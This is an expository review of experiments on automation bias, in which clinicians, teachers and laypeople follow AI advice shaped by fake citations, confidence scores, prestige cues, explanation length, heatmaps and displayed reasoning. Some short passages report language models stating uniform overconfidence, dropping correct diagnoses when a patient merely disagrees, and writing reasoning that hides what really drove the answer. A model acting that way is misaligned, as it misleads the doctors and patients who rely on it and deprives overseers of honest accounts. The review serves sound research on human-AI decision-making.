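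Each doctor saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. For each patient, the doctor read the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, patients in both groups had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. The drug added 50 percentage points, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 different doctors, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

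The table's ratings and counts of treated patients come from the averages that Vinas and colleagues report. The recovery counts are what an average doctor would expect to see at the programmed rates.

| Per 30 patients | Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 (89%) | 16.7 (56%) | 23.5 (78%) | 11.0 (37%) |
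| Recovered after treatment | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Recovered without treatment | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors followed the labels in both experiments. When the drug worked, they treated about ten fewer "lowly sensitive" patients out of 30. Going untreated lowered each of those patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per doctor.

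Following the AI's labels also made them look accurate. In the first experiment, about 19 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 "lowly sensitive" ones, because doctors had treated more of the first group. Treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups. A doctor who noticed only which patients got better, without making that comparison, would conclude that the AI had sorted them well.

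Doctors who treated nearly everyone with the "highly sensitive" label also had too few untreated patients for the comparison they needed to judge the drug. A doctor who treated all 30 would see about 21 recover and wouldn't know how many would have recovered anyway. In both experiments, the average rating of the drug for this group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that percentage instead of the difference the drug made.

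In the second experiment, the average doctor left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, as good a rate as with the drug. Doctors still rated the drug at 47 for this group, so a lack of untreated patients can't fully explain why they overrated it. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened without it. Doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it higher, particularly for "lowly sensitive" patients (a correlation of 0.57). The causation could run in either direction, since doctors who think a drug works have a reason to give it more often.

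Vinas and colleagues conclude that the AI's classification outweighed the evidence from recoveries. This conclusion is harder to defend for the first experiment than for the second. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates would often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance. A careful doctor could see all 60 patients and still think that the AI might be right about a modest difference in sensitivity. The evidence against the useless drug was much stronger, so the same reasoning doesn't justify ratings as high as 68 and 47.

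The doctors also had no prior knowledge to check the AI against, because the disease didn't exist. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the classification could have been reasonable for this reason, and because doctors may have assumed that someone had validated it. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' ratings of the classification's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug.

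One patient's outcome, like most feedback in medicine, is also much less informative than the correct answers that Jones and colleagues gave their participants. If a "highly sensitive" patient stays ill, the label could still be correct, because the drug fails for some sensitive patients too.

### Invented tools, frequent errors and no human adviser

| | AI | How often it was wrong | Same cases without AI |
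|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch (mammograms) | Invented | 12 of the last 40 | No |
| Hedman (eardrums) | Invented | 3 of 21 | Yes |
| Kim (aneurysms) | Commercial product | False alarms in 10 of 20 scans | Yes |
| Rosbach (tumour cells) | Working research model | Substantial errors on about half | Yes |
| Vinas (drug sensitivity) | Invented | Labels had no value | No |

*Augmentation or erosion?* objects that Dratsch's AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in routine screening. A more accurate tool would probably do less total harm, since it would give wrong advice about fewer patients. But doctors might follow a larger share of its errors, because they would have fewer chances to become suspicious.

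A high rate of false alarms is also realistic when a disease is rare. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. If software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of people without one, a radiologist using it will see 19 true alarms and 49 false ones for every 1,000 people, even though the software is right about 95% of them.

None of these studies affected real patients' care, and most gave participants little clinical information. But doctors still take account of an AI's advice in more realistic settings. In the physical simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing an AI's suggested doses, some of which were unsafe.

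None of the five studies in the table compared the AI's wrong advice with the same advice from a human. They show that advice presented as an AI's can mislead doctors, but not that it misleads them more than a colleague's would. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, wrong advice misled participants to a similar degree whether it was presented as an AI's or a human's. Vinas and colleagues had also run an earlier version of their task with members of the public, without describing the classification as an AI's. Those participants also followed the false labels and rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients.

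## Citations, percentages and prestige as signs of authority

The invented AI in the eardrum experiment gave a probability for each diagnosis. These numbers may have added to its influence, but Hedman and colleagues did not test whether doctors would have followed it less if it had only named the disease. AI answers often come with a percentage, links or a confident phrase. Researchers can change these additions while keeping the answer the same, much as a source-label experiment changes only the stated author.

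Relying on such cues is often sensible. A cue is informative if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a writer gets 80 of 100 answers right, and finds a supporting reference for 72 of those but for only 9 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer with a reference is then right 89% of the time, and an answer without one 42% of the time. If software instead attaches a reference to all 100 answers, an answer with a reference is right only 80% of the time, but readers who haven't noticed the change will still assume 89%.

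### Links that support nothing

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each typed ten of their own questions into a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site cut them to at most three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the mouse passed over it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 saw addresses that were relevant to the answer, and the other 87 saw addresses that the site picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

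The site found even the relevant links by putting ChatGPT's finished answer into a Google search, so they were not sources for that answer in the usual sense. A person who cites something has normally had to find and read it, and risks embarrassment if it doesn't support the claim. Software removes that effort, and the risk of embarrassment matters only if readers check the citation.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The small difference between one and five could be due to chance, so people seem to have responded more to whether there were any citations than to how many there were.

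Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence is thin. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. That leaves it only 0.13 points higher than with no citations, based on the regression, or 0.26 points higher, based on the raw averages. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

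Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, which they did by moving the mouse over a citation number. They gave the answers they checked lower trust ratings. When they had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, no better than for answers with no citation. They may have distrusted these answers before checking them, since Ding and colleagues didn't choose who checked, and their own theory is that people check what they already distrust. People who checked a random citation also trusted the next few answers as much as before, which would be surprising if they had just noticed that the citation was irrelevant.

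*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on bad links. In this preregistered experiment (the researchers recorded their plans in advance), 4,927 Americans read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on public affairs. Reference links raised trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and it made no difference if the links were invented or broken. Each person in the links group saw both valid and invalid links, which makes this comparison fairly sensitive. The increase from links was larger among people without a college degree.

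However, links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine questions, and not on those about healthcare or adult vaccines. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 regular AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Those who saw source icons beneath the answer did not trust the chatbot significantly more than those who saw the answer alone. Icons that can't be clicked may be less persuasive than working links, or one screenshot may not give people enough to judge by.

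In all three experiments, members of the public rated answers, so the results measure trust rather than deference. Doctors who use AI to summarise research see citations constantly and have more practice than the public at judging them, but they have little time to open each one.

### A score of 87%

In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese student paper about online education. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented program, AcademicCheck, that put the paper's "AI content" at 7% or 87%. For half of the teachers, the program also marked four rather formulaic sentences in red, with wording that invited a closer look.

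| AcademicCheck report | Average grade (0–100) | Perceived likelihood of AI authorship (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 2.23 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 2.92 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 5.93 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 6.35 |

Without highlighting, the paper's grade was 13 points lower when the score was 87% than when it was 7%. Highlighting sentences in red made no clear difference to the grade when the score was 7%, but lowered the grade by another 9 points when the score was 87%. A teacher who already suspects the student may read a stock phrase as proof.

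One of the rules for discarding responses probably exaggerated the effect. In the 87% groups, it could exclude teachers who rated the paper highly but thought an AI had probably written it, as someone who judged quality and authorship separately might. But Du and colleagues discarded only 18 of 232 responses, so this can't explain most of the 13-point gap.

A precise number such as "87%" suggests that a program has measured something, so a teacher may take it as a sign of computational expertise and therefore as evidence about the paper. The number could also anchor the teacher's judgment, even if the teacher knew it was arbitrary. Du and colleagues mention both effects and write that the label can "anchor judgments of both source and quality".

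Anchoring on the number itself would have pulled teachers' grades, given out of 100, up toward 87 or down toward 7. But the grades were lower after 87% than after 7%, so the teachers must have been responding to what the number meant. For the likelihood of AI authorship, deference to expertise and anchoring both predict a higher estimate after 87%, so the study can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require another group who saw the same 87% from a source with no expertise, such as a student's guess.

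The experiment also does not show that precision mattered, because every teacher saw a percentage rather than a phrase like "probably AI". There was no group without a report, so some of the gap could come from teachers who found 7% reassuring and graded generously.

A percentage is trustworthy when its source is calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the claims it rates at 87% turn out to be true. Weather forecasters can earn this trust because everyone sees the weather the next day. The teachers knew nothing about AcademicCheck's record, and only 16 of them had used such a tool. Real detectors also produce false alarms, and Du and colleagues cite research showing that some wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers especially often.

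The label "AI content: 87%" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an AI wrote 87% of the text, or that there is an 87% chance that an AI wrote it. Warren and colleagues found similar confusion when they interviewed eight young AI users about chatbots that state their confidence. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again.

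Warren and colleagues assigned each answer high or low confidence regardless of whether it was right. Depending on the version, participants saw this confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), a high or low label, or a sentence about how well sources agreed. The answers concerned a houseplant, a physics problem and the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

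| What varied | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

An arbitrary statement of confidence therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small, and percentages were no more persuasive than words. The effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly by topic, although Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well on medical questions. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator stopped mattering, but their trust fell further if the chatbot had seemed confident.

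Li and Aral tested a percentage that was even easier to fake, the share of "users who found this helpful". They displayed it beneath an answer and drew the figure at random, either from 65% to 95% or from 5% to 35%. People trusted answers with low figures less. This cue is ordinarily somewhat informative, since other users may know things the reader doesn't, but anyone who controls the screen can make up the number.

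### Journal names and impressive descriptions

Prestige, unlike a percentage, usually takes years to acquire. A leading journal rejects most of what it receives, so its name is some evidence that a study is good. The name is much weaker evidence that the study is relevant to a particular question. Relevance is what matters in abstract screening, when researchers conducting a systematic review read titles and abstracts to decide which studies to consider further.

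*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), from Utrecht University, reports preregistered experiments on this task that varied both an AI's opinion and a journal's name in a 3 × 3 design. Each participant received AI recommendations to include abstracts, AI disapprovals, or no AI input. Every participant saw some abstracts with a prestigious journal name, some with a non-prestigious one, and some with none. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals.

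The AI's opinion had a "strong and consistent" influence in all three samples. Journal prestige had a limited effect, mainly leading people to wrongly include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal's name. The researchers do not single out the combination of prestige and AI approval.

This doesn't mean that people respect AI more than they respect leading journals. The AI gave a verdict on the question participants faced, while the journal's name was at best indirect evidence, so a sensible person would give the verdict more weight. Each participant also saw all three journal cues and could compare them, but received only one kind of AI input. No group got the same verdicts from a human colleague, so the experiments can't show that the verdicts were persuasive because they came from an AI.

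Wrong disapprovals are probably the more serious problem in practice. Reviewers who include an irrelevant study will usually discover the mistake when they read it in full, but if they exclude a relevant one, they may never look at it again, and a medical guideline based on the review will lack its evidence.

Designers can also make a system seem prestigious by describing it in grand terms. In an experiment with a job interview training system, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that people agreed more with an AI's outputs when they read that the model was more sophisticated and advanced. Such a description is easy to write, so it provides little evidence of the system's quality unless someone independent has tested it.

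### Confident wording

A colleague who says "I'm sure" is usually right more often than one who says "I think so", partly because people who are often sure and wrong lose credibility. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond when a language model uses such phrases. In the main experiment, 179 people each saw a model's answers to 40 trivia or exam questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers had prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

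Each step up in stated certainty raised people's estimates, for all three models tested and both kinds of question. But the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Answers that began with "I am not sure" often went on to give reasons for doubt, which may also have lowered people's confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues read out the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, this probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. People were better at telling right answers from wrong when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. Confident wording can therefore be a useful cue if developers tie it to a measure that tracks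 accuracy.

More recent work suggests that stated confidence is often uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. The models in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, whatever their internal certainty. Of the diagnoses that one model, MedGemma-27B, rated 5, it dropped 1.9% when the patient raised no objection, but 26.7% when the patient disagreed without suggesting an alternative. A doctor that certain would want a reason before changing a diagnosis. Stated confidence is unreliable partly because models overrate their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that their confidence was closer to their true accuracy when the answer appeared to come from the user.

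Tone seemed to matter much less in a study of medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to assess 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever. People generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and the tone made little difference to their reactions. They trusted inaccurate advice about 2 points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale, but 36% still agreed that one inaccurate answer, about a headache with visual disturbance, was accurate.

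This doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues, whose least certain answers began with "I am not sure", because a softly worded instruction to rest and drink water still tells people what to do. The medical study is also much weaker evidence about tone, because it didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. No clinician had checked which answers were accurate.

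Explicit warnings lower trust more reliably than a tentative tone does, but people may not act on them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of AI health information reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. They didn't change how confident people felt in their decisions about whether to rely on it.

### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only the statement of certainty (about 9 words including the answer). People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether those answers were right. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the analysis favoured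 no real difference between the two.

Long explanations contain more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Most participants knew too little about the exam questions to assess those reasons. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Deferring was the better policy for them, even though the explanations didn't help them tell when to defer.

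A long, detailed answer from a person suggests knowledge and effort. A language model can write one in seconds on any subject, but length may still be informative. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers to legal questions tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). This seems to be because more capable models happen to write more, not because accuracy requires length. The second most accurate model wrote some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words, and experts needed only 536 on average. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot's longer answers are more likely to be right than its shorter ones.

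In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an answer did not predict how much it persuaded people. But tailoring answers to the user added only 21 words on average, much less than the difference between a bare answer and a full paragraph. Greater length may also explain some of the language model's advantage over human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which did not hold length constant.

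## Explanations and displayed reasoning in clinical AI

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Many models now also provide displayed reasoning, a step-by-step account of their "thinking" that appears before the answer. A doctor who asks about a patient's chest pain might watch the model list possible causes, rule one out, go back to it and then settle on another.

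Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displayed reasoning leads people to defer to AI for bad reasons, and that developers and teachers should discourage it. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment. They describe the evidence from everyday use as largely anecdotal and turn to medicine because researchers have run experiments there. Those experiments mostly tested other kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps, so they are more relevant to some parts of the argument than others.

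### From apparent thinking to deference

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, each based on the text so far. Developers train "reasoning" models to write intermediate text first because this lets the model do more computation before answering and tends to improve the final answer. The intermediate text affects the answer, but it may leave out other influences. For example, a model might favour a diagnosis because the doctor's question hinted at it, yet write only about the patient's symptoms.

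Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful if it represents the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 that found it is not always faithful. Users may also see a smaller model's summary, or a status message such as "analysing", instead of the reasoning itself.

Explanations of older medical AI may also fail to show what the system used. Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that graded dementia from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. The researchers used a method called LIME to estimate which brain regions influenced each network's grading, and it highlighted partly different regions for each. The networks may have used different regions, but LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the network, so the highlighted regions may not be the ones the network used.

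According to Lack and colleagues, displayed reasoning makes a model look like a thinker because it reads like a person deliberating. People hand over a judgement only to something that seems capable of judging, so this appearance makes it conceivable to defer to the model. They call the humanlike appearance "a vehicle, not a driver of deference" because the ability to think isn't itself a reason to defer. Other people can think too, but most would be a poor choice for working out a drug dose. On their account, people defer when they also believe that the model is more objective, computationally stronger and more expert than they are.

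The weakest part of this argument is the claim that people must see a system as a thinker before they defer to it. Drivers follow a navigation app without imagining that it deliberates. Lack and colleagues are inconsistent about calculators, writing first that people don't usually treat them as epistemic authorities and later that many people regularly do. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice misled members of the public even when the AI showed only a diagnosis and a confidence level. People can therefore defer without seeing any reasoning, though displayed reasoning might increase deference.

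Lack and colleagues also worry that people will infer from a model's skill at one task that it must be good at others, a mistake they call the fallacy of composition. A program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly on rarer diseases, or on scans from a different population. The same inference is often reasonable for a human radiologist, whose training and judgement support many skills. People who see a model as a thinker may assume that its skills are connected in the same way.

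This inference can be reasonable with general-purpose language models, since a model that does well on one kind of medical question is probably better than average on others. But doing well on one kind of question is weak evidence of how the model will perform on any particular task, and a fluent account of its "thinking" adds little to that evidence.

### When an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

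Lack and colleagues take their idea of epistemic authority from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Her strict "pre-emption thesis" holds that once a person accepts a source as an authority, the source's word replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence instead of becoming one more piece of evidence.

Suppose a family doctor thinks a mole looks harmless, but a dermatologist who examines it says it is a melanoma. On the pre-emption view, the family doctor should drop their own impression altogether (a weight of advice of 1), rather than treat it as weak evidence against the dermatologist's stronger evidence. The dermatologist has already considered how harmless the mole looks, so counting the family doctor's impression would only add a less reliable reading of the same facts.

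Deferring to an authority makes sense when the authority has all the relevant information, but less sense when a family doctor knows that a patient's mole hasn't changed in twenty years and the software advising the doctor has seen only a photograph.

Lack and colleagues cite an earlier interview study, led by a member of their team, to show that clinicians already treat AI as an authority in this strict sense. Some participants responded to a faulty explanation by saying that "the model must know something I don't". The researchers interviewed 16 people, all but one of them clinicians, about an imaginary four-month-old baby on a ventilator. The baby had trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, and had recently had heart surgery. A simulated model gave a 60% chance that doctors could remove the breathing tube without needing to put it back within 48 hours.

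The interviewers then showed seven displays of information about the model and its prediction. Two of them contradicted each other about how much trisomy 18 affected this baby's risk. The baby's history of difficult intubations suggested that the condition mattered. Many participants missed the contradiction. When the interviewers raised it, some assumed that the model had a reason, while others concluded that the model was unreliable.

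Although the remark does sound like pre-emption, the participants treated the prediction as one consideration among several when they made their decisions. Nearly all of them chose to leave the tube in for the time being, even though most saw the prediction as broadly legitimate, because they thought they could do more to prepare the baby first. Some participants deferred to the model about what an explanation meant, which is a smaller step than deferring to it about how to treat a patient. The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

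Explanations are also difficult to use as evidence of pre-emption. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis because the stated reasons seem good is still weighing reasons, perhaps badly, while one who takes an authority's word doesn't need them. Displayed reasoning is an authority cue only to the extent that the presence of reasons impresses people, whatever those reasons are. One way to tell whether people are weighing the reasons or just responding to their presence is to test whether bad reasons persuade them as much as good ones.

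### Heatmaps that should have exposed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is using bad reasons. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw an AI's predictions for six patients.

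The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports. Each explanation was a heatmap over the patient's chest X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

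| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from about 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith report that the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this loss when the models were biased. With the standard model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance in a study with about 230 clinicians per group and six patients each.

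To catch the biased model, a clinician had to notice that the highlights fell on bone, recognise low bone density as a sign of age, and work out that the model was predicting pneumonia from age. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how the model used them. Sarah Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself.

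The result particularly supports Lack's objection that users might still accept wrong answers even if developers made the displayed reasoning perfectly faithful. Jabbour's heatmaps pointed to the irrelevant feature the model was using, but clinicians still did no better.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that explanations make people follow wrong advice. The biased predictions misled participants even without a heatmap, and adding one did not correct this. A heatmap also doesn't look much like human thought, so the experiment doesn't test whether apparent thinking increases deference.

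Lack and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Catalina Gomez and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* on a specialist AI for glaucoma referrals in primary care. They use it and Jabbour's study as evidence that explanations affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. They base the stronger claim, that explanations make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations, on a 2021 study of how clinicians choose antidepressants.

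*AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI second opinions, describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by language models increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The increase doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance, because a diagnosis can be correct even when its explanation contains errors.

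### Skin diagnoses explained by a language model

Xu and colleagues compared written explanations with images in experiments on both the public and physicians. In the melanoma experiment with the public, one group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V.

| What the AI showed | Accuracy change, AI right | Accuracy change, AI wrong |
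|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is 1.5 to 1.7 times the gain. The explanations seem to have changed how much people followed the AI, with little effect on how well they judged it.

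Dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations, which helps show whether people respond to good reasons or to the mere presence of reasons. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised accuracy by about 12 points more than poor heatmaps did. This is some of the best clinical evidence that fluent reasons can work as an authority cue. But the two formats differ in more than fluency, because a poor heatmap may be confusing, while a poor paragraph still names the diagnosis and lists features that sound medical.

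A separate image model classified the mole, and GPT-4V only wrote reasons for that classification afterward. GPT-4V's explanation therefore could not have been a record of how the image model reached its answer. Displayed reasoning is different because the model writes it before answering, and it can affect the answer. Readers may not notice the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how they would react to watching a model "think".

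Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses, with no options to choose from. On the four main diseases, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, and Lack and colleagues repeat this conclusion.

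The physicians' low starting point makes this conclusion doubtful. People who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the public started at about 70% and could fall much further. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred completely, but their accuracy doesn't change. Measuring how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of resistance.

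Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, a fairer comparison than the one with the public. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting a case right only when the AI did too. But that definition includes anyone who would have missed the other cases without help, so less skilled people will tend to count as deferential more often even if they ignore the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public had been less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest).

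The results for confidence are better evidence that expertise matters. Without AI, physicians' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. When the AI was wrong, written explanations still made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, while the other formats made it a worse one. For the public, written explanations made confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

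This benefit did not extend to the physicians' accuracy. Of the four formats, written explanations improved accuracy the least, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the AI's answer and confidence alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation can reduce overreliance when checking it takes less effort or skill than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose a model recommends 315 mg of a drug for a child. A doctor who sees only that number has to calculate the dose to check it. If the model also shows "15 mg per kg × 21 kg", a doctor who remembers that the child weighs 12 kg can see the mistake at once.

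This check works even if the displayed reasoning is unfaithful, because the child's weight is wrong however the model arrived at 315 mg. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* similarly argues that people rely on each other's explanations even though these often don't match the process behind their judgements. Faithfulness matters more when evaluating the tool itself, such as whether it diagnoses pneumonia from age, because reasons that sound good for one patient can hide a shortcut that will harm later patients.

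The same paper describes a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate when the AI provided a heatmap than when it gave no explanation. Jabbour's heatmaps did not keep biased models from misleading clinicians, which could be because they were harder to check. A radiologist can judge whether a highlighted spot is a lesion, but nobody can see on an X-ray that a model is relying on age. However, the two studies also used different tasks and different kinds of clinicians.

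*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* measured checking more directly, by tracking people's eyes as they interpreted chest X-rays with AI advice. Some people got explanations designed to be checked against the image. When the AI was wrong, this group looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, spent longer on the X-ray, and were less likely to adopt the wrong advice without checking it. They also correctly rejected more of the wrong advice, but the researchers did not treat that difference as firm evidence.

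Other clinical results are mixed:

| Study | Clinicians | Effect of adding explanations to AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) | Clinicians diagnosing melanoma | More trust and confidence, no significant gain in accuracy |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) | 76 dermatologists | Significantly higher accuracy, with no link to experience |
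| Brain scans, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy of 88.5% instead of 87.7%, not a significant gain |

Lack and colleagues fear that trust will rise without a clear gain in accuracy, as it did in the 2023 melanoma study. The 2024 result is more encouraging, but overall accuracy can improve simply because clinicians accept more advice from a good AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance on a mix of right and wrong recommendations. The study's score combined accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so the improvement alone doesn't show that clinicians caught more errors. Studies with only right advice, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* and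 Gaube's follow-up with arrows on X-rays, can't show this either.

An explanation that is easy to check can also mislead readers who don't know what the result of the check means. In one of Xu's cases, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma. The written explanation said that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel reassured that the AI was right, without knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

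Explanations are better suited to exposing false alarms than missed findings. A radiologist can examine a spot that the AI has marked. But if the AI labels an X-ray clear, the radiologist has to search the whole image to check, which is the original task.

A fluent explanation can also discourage people from checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 non-experts whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants found these documents the most useful source of information, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. They turned to the documents when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, but this helps catch errors only if readers can recognise a flawed explanation. People who trusted the AI more also tended to rely more on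 its explanations.

### Taking the reasons off the screen

Lack and colleagues propose that people "actively discourage" asking models to give users reasons for their answers, and that AI literacy training warn against it. In their conclusion, they more mildly recommend caution, with active limits in high-stakes settings. Models could still reason internally, which can improve their answers. The restriction would last until researchers had shown that displayed reasoning is faithful and useful and helps people reject wrong answers.

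Clinicians would rely on studies of how well a tool works rather than on the reasoning it displays. Lack and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Alex John London, who compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help a certain group of patients. A doctor could likewise use an AI because studies show that it improves outcomes, and could learn from those studies which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

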